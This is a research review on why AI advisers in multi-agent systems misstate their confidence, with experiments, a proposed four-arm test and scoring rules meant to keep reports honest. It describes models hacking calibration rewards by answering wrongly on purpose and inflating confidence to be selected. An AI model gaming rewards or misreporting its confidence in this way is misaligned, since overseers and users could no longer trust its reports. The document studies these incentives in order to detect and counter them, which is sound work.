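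Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that giving the Brier score too much weight can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose, which they call *confidence reward hacking*. If the Brier score counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns zero, so the model does better by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong.

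They tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, using a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% | 2% |

Some of the models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, training with the double Brier score as the reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the same reward barely changed accuracy, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong. Models therefore don't always learn to cheat when the reward gives them an incentive to.

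A selection benefit encourages exaggeration, the opposite of this hacking. A designer who tries to outweigh that benefit by increasing only the weight on the Brier score may teach the adviser to fail on purpose. Increasing the reward for correctness by the same factor avoids this, though advisers just below the cutoff would still gain by exaggerating.

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that always make honesty the best policy but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models generally ended up more overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence less. Training doesn't reach the ideal report exactly, so the penalties for small errors affect which reports a model learns to give. A small bias in a trained adviser is therefore weak evidence that it learned to seek selection.

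### Training advisers that share their confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model debate a question and see one another's answers and confidence. Zhu and colleagues reward each copy for answering correctly itself and for a logarithmic score on its stated confidence (0 to 10). A copy gains nothing directly when others adopt its answer.

In their simple model of debate among identical agents, discussion doesn't change the expected belief in the right answer. But if the agents give more weight to confident answers, and those answers are more often right, the belief should improve from round to round. With five copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and five rounds, the method raised accuracy over ordinary debate from 84.7% to 91.0% on school mathematics and from 33.9% to 35.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These results measure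 accuracy, so they don't show how well calibrated the agents became. The theory suggests that if a selection benefit led all the agents to inflate their confidence until it no longer tracked correctness, the expected gain from sharing it would disappear.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of agents in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. In their system, MASCAL, an upstream agent answers part of a question and passes its answer and confidence to a downstream agent, which decides whether to search for more evidence. They first trained the upstream agent on correctness and calibration. Then they froze its weights and trained the downstream agent to use its reports, so the upstream agent was never rewarded for being believed.

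On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the upstream agent's Brier score was 0.097, compared with 0.158 for an agent trained only on the task. Across three question sets, the full system was right 59.0% of the time. A similar system that did not pass along confidence was right 47.5% of the time, less often than a single agent working alone (50.5%).

Fan and colleagues also changed the upstream confidence number at test time while leaving the rest of the report alone. Hiding the number reduced accuracy from 59.0% to 50.0%, and replacing it with a random one reduced accuracy to 49.3%. When the downstream agent instead reviewed complete mathematics solutions, hiding the number reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, but random numbers reduced it by almost six. The downstream agent could judge a solution by its content when it had no confidence number, but a random number misled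 it.

The downstream agent searched more when the upstream agent reported low confidence. If the upstream agent had kept learning and earned a reward each time the downstream agent accepted its answer without another search, training would probably have raised the confidence it reported. A downstream agent that was also learning might then have started to ignore the number, and most of the benefit of sharing it could have been lost. Freezing the upstream agent prevents this but also stops it from adapting to new tasks. Later training it on user approval or task volume would bring back the incentive to overstate confidence.

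*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents gain influence without being trained to seek it. Groups of five language-model agents discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and the researchers estimated how much each agent's initial view shaped the final answer. An agent's confidence, especially relative to the others', was a leading predictor of its influence. More competent agents also tended to have more influence, so following confidence was partly sensible.

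This is only indirect evidence that exaggeration would work, because Bause and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly an agent's initial probabilities favored one answer, and the agents didn't tell one another these probabilities. But assigned roles, such as "doctor" or "careless student", also changed an agent's influence, which suggests that sounding confident matters too. If agents respond to relative confidence, rewarding influence could make advisers escalate as they would in a contest, each trying to sound surer than the rest.

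Rewarding influence need not encourage exaggeration if the reward also depends on whether the listener should have been persuaded. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of using reinforcement learning. A second model acted as the listener and accepted or rejected each answer based on how confident it sounded. The training ranked the outcomes as follows:

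1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Suppose an adviser gets a reward of 1 if the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, 1/3 if the listener rejects a right answer, and 0 if the listener accepts a wrong one. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* when the listener accepts its answer and *p*/3 + (1 − *p*) when the listener rejects it. Acceptance gives the higher expected reward only when *p* is above 60%. An adviser that believes it is 70% likely to be right therefore has an incentive to sound convincing, while one that believes it is 50% likely to be right has an incentive to get its answer rejected.

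In a test with people, this training reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47%, without significantly reducing how many right answers they accepted. The models hedged more when unsure and sounded more authoritative when right. The ranking still gives an adviser little reason to distinguish 70% confidence from 90%, because both are on the same side of the threshold. It rewards a useful signal of whether to accept an answer, which may be enough for a listener who only has to make that choice.

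### Learners with visible and hidden identities

No experiment appears to have trained the same advisers once with visible identities and once with hidden ones and compared their confidence reports. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It studied cooperation in a video game called Clean Up, in which five players earn points by picking apples. The apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a nearby river, and each player would rather pick apples while the others clean.

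McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents with identifiable players and another 120 with anonymous ones. Every agent had its own neural network and shared no weights with the others. Besides its apples, each received an added reward for reputation:

−*α* × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − *β* × (excess above it).

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew *α* from between 2.4 and 3.0 and *β* from between 0.16 and 0.20, so contributing less than average was penalized about 15 times as heavily as contributing more by the same amount. In the identifiable condition, players had different colors and the agents could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and the agents received corrupted data on contributions.

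Identifiable agents cleaned significantly more and took turns at the river more often, and their groups collected more apples. The same differences appeared among 120 people who played both versions. By the end of training, the reputation term was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues think that it mainly helped the agents discover that cleaning was worthwhile.

The experiment shows that hiding identities can greatly change how independent learners behave. But its designers had built a concern for reputation into the reward, so it doesn't show that tracking an adviser would create that concern. The anonymous condition also removed useful information about what the others were doing, so the change in behavior can't be attributed to reputation alone.

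The effect of reputation also depends on the behavior being rewarded. An agent in Clean Up has to give up apples to look generous, and its cleaning helps the group whatever its motive. An adviser can raise its stated confidence without giving anything up unless someone checks the answer, and the higher number helps nobody. If the same reward applied to stated confidence, an adviser below the group's average would have a strong incentive to raise its number, and one above the average would have only a weak incentive to lower it. Visible identities could then make reports less honest, even though they made the players in Clean Up more cooperative.

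## Testing a system for distortion caused by tracking

Making players anonymous in the Clean Up experiment removed useful information about them as well as their reputations, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of tracking. A test of advisers has to turn tracking on and off without changing the advisers' answers, their evidence or the reward for being chosen. The top-two experiment by Zhou and colleagues already has fixed answers, a neutral report as a control, and reports made with and without selection, and lacks only a condition in which the coordinator remembers.

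### The four-arm test

The adviser first answers each question, and the tester saves the answer and the evidence behind it. In a fresh context that mentions no incentive, the tester asks the adviser how likely the answer is to be right, which gives the adviser's neutral report. The tester then shows it the same question, evidence and answer in four more fresh contexts, asking each time only for a confidence report.

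The four arms cover every combination of two settings, selection and tracking, each of which can be on or off. With selection on, an adviser's report affects whether the coordinator chooses that adviser in the current round. With selection off, the coordinator chooses at random. With tracking on, the report and its result go into a record under the adviser's name, and the coordinator uses that record in later rounds. With tracking off, the coordinator can't link the report to the adviser later, and this is stated in the prompt.

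Suppose an adviser whose neutral report is 70% gives these average reports (the numbers are invented):

| | Without selection | With selection | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| Tracked | 66% | 76% | +10 |
| Effect of tracking | −4 | −9 | −5 |

The +15 is the effect of wanting to be chosen when reports aren't tracked. The −4 is the effect of reputation alone, which the theory of reputational cheap talk describes. The −9 is the effect of adding tracking when advisers are already picked by confidence. The −5 in the corner is the difference between these two effects of tracking, and it measures how much tracking weakens the response to selection. If the adviser believes 70%, tracking makes its reports more honest with selection on and slightly less honest with selection off. An experiment with only two arms would find only one of these effects.

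Both selection arms must use the same rule to choose the current adviser, such as picking the one that states the highest confidence. If the tracked arm also used past records for this choice, an adviser with a good record could state lower confidence and still be chosen, and comparing the arms would not separate this effect from the adviser's concern for the future. All four arms must also use the same rule for checking answers. Many systems check only the answers they use, so an adviser can keep a likely failure off its record by stating low confidence so that its answer isn't used.

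Advisers with good records may distort their confidence reports in a different direction from advisers with poor ones, so the experimenter should assign good and poor records at random within the tracked arms. The prompt should also say how many rounds remain, because a record has no value in the last round.

### Keeping the arms comparable

Fixing the answers avoids a problem in Arghal and colleagues' mathematics test, where the model answered each question again inside the game and got more wrong. It also avoids grading errors. Inside the game, 16.6% of the model's answers were not a bare option letter, compared with 0.5% outside it. A program that read only the first letter would have marked all of those answers wrong.

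Handing an answer back to the model that wrote it seems to have little effect on the model's confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) did this with five small open models, and average confidence never changed by more than about two percentage points. But the experimenter must copy the answer exactly, because on a set of trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with another raised the models' stated confidence by 11 points.

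Testers should also ask for confidence at the same point in every arm. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a model that reports before it starts thinking estimates its chance of solving the question, while one that reports afterwards judges a particular answer.

Small differences between prompts can have larger effects than the incentive under study. When Arghal and colleagues asked the model to predict the user's response as well as choose a report, it bluffed 21 percentage points less often. Telling it that the user was rational made almost no difference. To check whether the adviser understood the record, experimenters should therefore ask it in a separate run. The prompts also have to specify what the listener wants. When Arghal and colleagues left this out, the model often assumed that dishonest agents report the opposite of the truth, and it understated its chances on easy tasks to be chosen.

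### Estimating the private belief

Comparing the arms doesn't require knowing the adviser's private belief, because an error that is the same in every arm cancels out. The belief does matter for judging whether a shift makes reports more honest. A drop from 85% to 76% makes the report more honest if the adviser believes 70%, but less honest if the adviser believes 90%.

The neutral report is the easiest estimate to get, and it uses the same scale as the other reports. But it includes ordinary overconfidence, sometimes so much that it has no room to rise. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. An incentive to exaggerate won't show in an adviser that already says 99%, so a pilot run should check that reports have room to rise.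 Neutral reports can also be nearly the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Kim and Kang's models reported only 5.6 points more confidence in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number.

A tester can read token probabilities without asking the model anything. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) studied these probabilities in debates about how to grade essays. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a score, and another, the Auditor, criticized its argument. A second model judged the quality of their reasoning. Token probabilities had an average correlation with judged quality of 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. They were also better at identifying seriously flawed arguments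 from the Constructor, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.804, compared with 0.634 for the Auditor.

Even these modest correlations are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest result. The gap between the two roles is also a reason not to compare an adviser that proposes answers with one that criticizes them.

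A more basic weakness is that token probabilities depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. If an experimenter read the probabilities separately in each arm, the change in prompt alone could look like a change in belief. It is safer to read them once, after the prompt that produced the answer, and use those values for all four arms.

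Token probabilities also partly measure how common a phrase is. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the log-probability the answer has when the prompt contains no question.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. This takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), and it measures confidence in the question more than in one particular line of reasoning. A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which 53 students each sampled models 50 times per question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and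 that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

This makes agreement a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it may still reflect the model's private belief, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 45 times in 50 may really be confident in it. Ding's results don't show whether it is, because a habit such as preferring a certain option letter could produce the same pattern.

If the experimenter supplies the odds, as in the Confidence Game, and the adviser accepts them, there is no need to estimate what the adviser believes. But willingness to misreport a given number may not carry over to real questions. With one prompt, Arghal and colleagues' model bluffed on 62% of the tasks that the prompt described as hard, and on 65% of real questions where its plain confidence was below 60%. With the prompt used for their main results, the figures were 56% and 81%, although the 81% is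 based on only 68 answers.

For most systems, the best main estimate is probably the average of several neutral reports. Giving an adviser the odds works well as a separate test of whether it will misstate a number it knows.

### Measuring the shift

The *signed shift* is calculated by subtracting the neutral report on each item from the arm's report on the same item, then averaging the differences. It shows whether reports rose or fell on average, but it is zero if half rise by ten points and half fall by ten. The experimenter should also measure how far reports move away from 50% and how far they move towards what the listener expects.

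Calibration error and discrimination are also useful to compare across the arms. The answers are fixed, so accuracy is the same in every arm, and any difference in either measure comes from the confidence reports.

The *crossing rate* is the share of reports below the selection cutoff in the neutral condition that reach it in a given arm. An average can hide these crossings, since a mean rise of two points could come from every report rising by two, or from one report in ten rising by 20, from 65% to 85%, and clearing a cutoff of 80%. If the cutoff depends on rivals, every arm should use the same recorded rivals so that the cutoff doesn't change. Some unusually low neutral reports would rise on a second asking anyway. A second neutral report corrects for this by showing how many of the items below the cutoff in the first would have crossed it without an incentive.

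### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a mean shift of 0.02, or two percentage points, between two arms. The differences between paired reports have a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, the number of items is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02]² = 28² = 784.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many items, or 3,136.

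A standard deviation of 0.2 may be slightly too low. In the top-two experiment, a neutral second report differed from the first by 0.185 on average. If those differences followed a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.23, and the test would need about 1,050 items. The corner entry in the four-arm table needs even more items because it combines four noisy reports instead of two. If the noise in each report is independent and equally large, detecting a difference of 0.02 there takes twice as many items as in a single contrast.

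The 784 items must be independent questions, the unit used in the sample-size formula of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Asking 78 questions ten times each would not be enough. If the differences for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those 780 pairs carry about as much information as 142 independent pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for such repetition and can calculate sample sizes by simulation. Different advisers' answers to the same question are not independent either, so Zhou and colleagues resampled whole questions to calculate their margins of error.

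With four arms and several measures, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance, so the experimenter should name one main contrast in advance. For a designer deciding whether to add a record to a system that already selects by confidence, the main contrast is between the arms with and without tracking when selection is on.

### From pattern to likely cause

The direction of a shift suggests which incentive produced it, and a further change to the test can check the explanation.

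| Shift in the reports | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the listener's prior | Reputational herding | Reverse what the listener expects; the shift should reverse too |
| Towards 0 and 1 | Competition for rank, or an attempt to look able | Remove the rivals; a shift caused by rank should disappear |
| Upwards only | Selection benefit | Move the cutoff; reports should follow it |
| Downwards on hard tasks | Keeping likely failures off the record, or building a reputation for honesty | Record unchosen answers too; avoiding selection then protects nothing |

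Many questions can't separate these causes. For example, if an adviser believes a program is 70% likely to pass its tests and the listener expects 90%, the first three causes all predict a report above 70%. If the listener instead expects 20%, herding would lower the report, while the other two would still raise it. Programs that the adviser thinks have only a 20% chance of passing can separate rank from selection. An adviser competing for the best accuracy score would report less than 20%, while one that wants to be chosen for its confidence would report more.

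The last row has the least supporting evidence. Arghal and colleagues' model understated its chances on only 33 of about 2,000 easy tasks, too few to test their theory of when understatement is advantageous. A downward shift may also be harmless. An overconfident adviser might think harder about its answer when someone keeps a record, which should improve its calibration without harming its discrimination.

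Ordinary overconfidence can look like the third pattern, but it should also appear in the neutral report and in the anonymous arm without selection. Conformity is harder to separate from herding. An adviser that is told what the listener expects may move towards that view because it treats the expectation as evidence, not out of concern for its reputation. The neutral prompt and all four arms should therefore state the same expectation. Movement that appears without tracking is then conformity, and only the additional movement in the tracked arms counts as herding.

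### Training with stable and shuffled names

For advisers that learn from reward, the equivalent test is to train matched pairs of systems from the same starting weights, on the same questions and with the same reward. In one system of each pair, every adviser keeps its name. In the other, a program reassigns the names before every round, because if it did so only between episodes, the coordinator could still track each adviser within an episode. The episodes must also be long enough for a damaged reputation to reduce the adviser's reward. Otherwise, finding no difference between the systems would be weak evidence about the effect of tracking.

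Shuffling gives every name roughly the same record, so a coordinator that adapts will rely more on stated confidence, which increases the benefit of exaggerating. The shuffled advisers might then become bolder even if none of them would have cared about a record. To prevent this, the coordinator should give stated confidence the same fixed weight in both systems. In the shuffled system, it should also use trust scores copied from the stable one and assigned to names at random. A formula is a better coordinator here than a language model, which might recognize advisers by their writing.

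Training can raise confidence in every context, so a neutral report may no longer be neutral afterward. The experimenter can instead ask both systems to judge the same answers, written by the original model, and compare their reports with the original model's reports and with the outcomes. Using the same answers matters because Kim and Kang found that models were 4.4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

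Two training runs can differ by luck, so testing one pair of systems on thousands of questions shows only whether those two differ. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of pairs. If tracking had no effect, six pairs would all differ in the same direction about 3% of the time, so a simple test of direction at the 5% level needs at least six pairs.

### When the listener reacts to names

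Listeners can also treat the same message differently because of the name on it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured this in *When Identity Skews Debate*, using debates among five copies of a language model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one other copy's, with labels showing which was which. When the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues counted how often the copy adopted its peer's answer (*conformity*) and how often it kept its own (*obstinacy*).

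In their model of debate, the gap between these two rates is

[(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (weight on the peer − weight on itself)] / total weight.

Between identical copies, the difference in beliefs should average to zero, so any remaining gap comes from the labels. Removing the labels should make a model give itself and its peer equal weight. The *identity bias coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. It is positive if labels make a model defer to its peer and negative if they make it favor itself.

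The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. The largest gap was for Qwen-32B on medical questions. With labels, it adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024. The model also switched from a right answer to its peer's wrong one 64.3% less often without labels, but from a wrong answer to a right one only 14.9% less often. Some gaps remained without labels, including one of −0.157 for Llama-8B on the same questions, so the assumption that beliefs average out doesn't always hold.

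These labels said only "self" or "peer" and carried no track record, so the results show that naming advisers can change a listener's decisions before there is any history to use. They do not show how listeners use reputations. In a test of tracking, the listener might defer to named advisers whatever they report. The advisers would then have less to gain from exaggerating, and their reports might become more honest for a reason unrelated to the record.

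Using a listener that follows a fixed formula avoids the problem in the four-arm test. The experimenter can test the real listener separately by giving it the same reports in three versions: without names, with names but no history, and with names and a history. The difference between the first two measures the listener's reaction to names, and the difference between the last two measures its use of the record.

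## Choosing a remedy

If a test shows that tracking distorts an adviser's reports, the simplest response is to stop tracking. The designer removes the names from messages, or reassigns them before every round, so that no report can help or harm an adviser later. This takes little work. Choi and colleagues removed the labels from their debates by editing the prompt, without retraining any model.

Without a record, a coordinator loses information about which advisers are reliable. Suppose one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and both always claim to be 90% sure. With a record, the coordinator follows the better adviser and is right 80% of the time, but without one it has to pick at random and is right 70% of the time. The loss would be smaller if stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but in Armstrong's pool of models it often didn't.

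Anonymity also doesn't remove any benefit an adviser gets from being chosen. If the coordinator picks the most confident adviser, an anonymous adviser gains from exaggerating and loses nothing in later rounds. The model in the Confidence Game seemed to bluff less when it considered whether it would be trusted later, and anonymity would remove that restraint. Hiding names therefore works best where confidence doesn't decide who is chosen, for example where the coordinator takes an unweighted vote or runs every answer through a test suite.

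### Keeping the record away from the advisers

A middle course is to have a separate program, the scorer, keep the record. It logs each adviser's reports and results, estimates how often that adviser's "90%" is right, and passes a corrected number to the coordinator. Nobody tells the advisers about the record, and it never affects their rewards. Armstrong's coordinator worked much like this. The scorer can correct an adviser's calibration, but if the adviser's reports no longer separate its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones, the scorer can't recover that information.

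Keeping the decision rule secret is weak protection on its own. Boutilier finds that hiding how forecasts are turned into decisions reduces an expert's incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose an adviser is 70% confident, receives a Brier score, and gains 0.20 from being consulted, which happens only if its report reaches a cutoff. If it knows the cutoff is 80%, it gains a net 0.19 by reporting 80% instead of 70%. If it thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, its best report is still 80%, but the net gain is only 0.01. A prompted model would probably not misreport for so small a gain.

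For an adviser in training, the designer also has to keep the coordinator's choices out of the reward. A team could easily break this rule later by fine-tuning its advisers on answers that users accepted, or by retiring the advisers that the coordinator rarely picks. Either practice would let the hidden record influence which ways of reporting persist.

### Deducting the selection benefit

Sometimes advisers will gain from being chosen whatever the designer does, for instance when their owners earn a fee per job. A proper score alone then fails to keep reports honest near a cutoff. Boutilier proposes deducting the benefit from the adviser's pay. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall if it is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster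 gains from her decision, so the gain from the hall cancels out and only the score remains.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's cutoff, as long as she promises to deduct from his payment whatever he gains from her decision. Boutilier proves that every payment rule under which honesty is optimal has this form. But a forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway may prefer to say nothing, and she might have to pay him as much as he would gain from the hall to get a report from him. A team that runs its own agents can require them to report.

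Zhou and colleagues call this rule *compensated proper scoring* and compare it with their own *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism* (APSM), which pays each adviser

−*G* − *P* + (*z*/*ε*) × (*xy* + *ηS*).

- *G* is the benefit of being chosen, which the payment takes back.
- *P* is the pivot charge, the value that the other advisers' answers lose because this adviser takes a place. The coordinator calculates it from their reports. An adviser that isn't chosen pays nothing.
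- *xy* is a credit for being useful. The value of the adviser's place is *x* (zero if it isn't chosen), and *y* is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- *S* is one minus the Brier score, and *η* sets its weight. It penalizes misreports that don't change who is chosen.
- *z*/*ε* allows for partial checking. The coordinator checks each answer with probability *ε*, including answers it didn't use. For checked answers *z* is 1, and dividing by *ε* keeps the average payment the same.

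Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the answer in it is right, and an adviser gains 1 by being chosen. The coordinator checks every answer, and *η* is 1. One adviser is 70% confident in its answer and its rival reports 80%, so the first adviser has to report more than 80% to be chosen.

| Payment rule | Expected payoff from reporting 70% | Expected payoff from reporting 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, benefit not deducted | 0.79 | 1.78 |
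| Compensated proper scoring | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| APSM | 0.79 | 0.68 |

With compensated proper scoring, the adviser loses only 0.01, on its Brier score, by exaggerating. With APSM it also loses an expected 0.10, because taking the place brings an expected credit of 0.70 and a deduction of 0.80, the reported value of the rival's answer. The adviser therefore bears the loss it causes by displacing a better answer.

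### How the payments performed

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules in their top-two experiment, using the tool that calculates the expected payoff of each possible report. Average distortion, measured from each agent's initial confidence, fell from 0.325 under the Brier score alone to 0.007 with compensated proper scoring and 0.014 with APSM.

| Payment rule | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Queries with the same choice and order as under initial confidence |
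|---|---|---|
| Brier score, benefit not deducted | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Compensated proper scoring, the simpler rule, did better on most measures, partly because agents chose the report with the highest payoff more often (93.7% of the time, against 86.7% with APSM). APSM did better in simulations where a program chose the reports and Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the program's payoff estimates. The errors changed the coordinator's choice in 11.2% of cases under APSM and 18.6% under compensated proper scoring.

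APSM was also less sensitive to errors in the deduction. When the coordinator misjudged the selection benefit by 5%, its choices matched those under honest reporting 46.5% of the time with APSM and about 15% with compensated proper scoring. This is because fewer advisers gain by exaggerating under APSM when some of the benefit remains. In the one-place example, deducting 0.95 instead of 1 leaves a benefit of 0.05. Exaggerating then pays off for advisers up to 22 points below the cutoff under compensated proper scoring, since 0.22² is about 0.05, but only for those within about five points under APSM. Even so, a match rate below half is poor for such a small error.

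Neither rule can improve on what the advisers believe. In a further experiment, agents first discussed their answers to improve their calibration. The average Brier score of their beliefs improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the search results chosen using those beliefs fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1. The discussion made confidence more accurate on average but less useful for ranking the agents.

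### What the payments assume

The payoff tool helped the agents a great deal. Zhou and colleagues did not test either payment rule without the tool, so we don't know whether a model that only reads a description of the payments would report honestly. The model in the Confidence Game misjudged payoffs simpler than these.

A trained adviser can learn the payoffs from experience, but partial checking makes those payoffs noisy. Checking 10% of answers instead of all multiplied the variance of payments by about 15 in the search task and 30 in a database-diagnosis task. The coordinator checked nobody in more than half of the rounds. The coordinator also can't save effort by checking only the answers it uses, because the unchosen advisers need scores too.

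The guarantee covers advisers that care only about the current round, but a track record matters because it affects later rounds. If the coordinator deducts the selection benefit exactly in every round, compensated proper scoring should still work, because an adviser's payoff is then its score whether or not anyone chooses it, and a better record doesn't increase that payoff. APSM seems less secure because an adviser still profits from a place when its answer is better than the one it displaces, and so has a reason to protect any record that affects who gets places. Neither rule can deduct benefits that the coordinator doesn't control, such as work from other clients who see the record, so those benefits act like an error in the deduction.

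### Replacing the contest with a lottery

When the benefit is a single prize, the designer can instead change how advisers win it. Witkowski and colleagues award it by a lottery in which accuracy buys better odds. With *n* advisers, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is one minus the Brier score. An adviser can't affect the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score, which means reporting what it believes.

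If two advisers both believe a claim is 70% likely to be true, an ordinary contest gives each a reason to report more confidence than the other. In the lottery, reporting certainty instead of 70% lowers an adviser's expected score from 0.79 to 0.70 and its chance of winning from 50% to 45.5%.

The lottery's drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. If both advisers are honest, and one knows that a claim has a 70% chance of being true while the other knows nothing and says 50%, the informed adviser wins an ordinary contest 70% of the time but the lottery only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no truthful contest can do better without sometimes favoring the less accurate forecaster. They assume that the odds of winning change smoothly with the reports and don't depend on the forecasters' identities.

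With many questions, the designer can hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then slowly approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. In the same example, the informed adviser needs about 1,000 questions to have a 90% chance of winning, compared with about 35 in an ordinary contest between honest advisers. This also requires that advisers learn nothing about one question from the result of another, which is doubtful for a batch of similar programming tasks. If not, the designer can average each adviser's odds over all the questions and hold one lottery, but adding questions then doesn't reduce the role of luck.

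The lottery is used because a prize can't be divided. Training rewards can be, so a training run doesn't need a random draw. Giving each adviser a reward equal to its probability of winning creates the same incentive.

### Lotteries for advisers that expect to return

A coordinator that relies on advisers' track records runs something like a new contest before every task, and advisers may care about winning any of them. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, designed weighting rules that keep experts honest if they care only about their influence in the next round. On forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, these rules were about as accurate as standard ones that don't guarantee honesty. Their guarantee doesn't cover an adviser that looks further ahead, such as one building a reputation over months.

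Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved that a lottery can keep such advisers honest no matter how much they value being chosen in each future round. Before each new task, the coordinator draws one adviser at random for every past task and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + (Brier score on that task)/4. The adviser with the fewest points gets the new task. An adviser that believes an outcome is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a 55.25% chance of a point if drawn, compared with 57.5% if it reports 100%. The proof depends on the coordinator redrawing every lottery before each task.

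The average loss of accuracy per task, compared with always using the best adviser, shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate, but more slowly than under ordinary rules with honest advisers. Over *T* tasks with *N* advisers, the total loss grows roughly with √(*TN*) instead of √(*T* log *N*). With 100 advisers, that might mean a loss about five times as large. Another version needs a report only from the chosen adviser, so the coordinator doesn't have to check unused answers. It learns by assigning some tasks to advisers at random. With ten advisers and 10,000 tasks, about 10% of the tasks are assigned this way.

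Exact honesty may not be worth this drawback. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result showing that, under a standard weighting rule, experts who care about all later rounds never gain by moving their reports more than a small distance from their beliefs. That distance shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

Komiyama and colleagues' lottery also can't send a question to whichever adviser is surest of the answer, which many coordinators want to do. It chooses the adviser from past results, before anyone reports on the current task. The coordinator can still use the adviser's report afterwards, for example to decide whether to check the answer. But if advisers gain from having their answers accepted unchecked, they again have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

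### Scoring advisers against their peers

A contest rewards gambling partly because a single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. If an event has a 5% chance and happens anyway, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces this noise by scoring forecasters against one another. Each forecast's score is its squared distance from the average forecast that the most accurate other forecasters, chosen using known outcomes, gave on the same question. If those forecasters averaged 4%, the forecaster who said 6% scores 0.0004.

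This removes much of the reason to gamble. An adviser that believes 70%, and expects the best peers to average 70%, can only lose by reporting 71%. But Srinivasan and colleagues prove honesty only for an ideal contest in which the organizer knows the true probabilities and forecasters' errors follow a suitable pattern, such as independent bell curves. They have no such proof for WOMAC itself.

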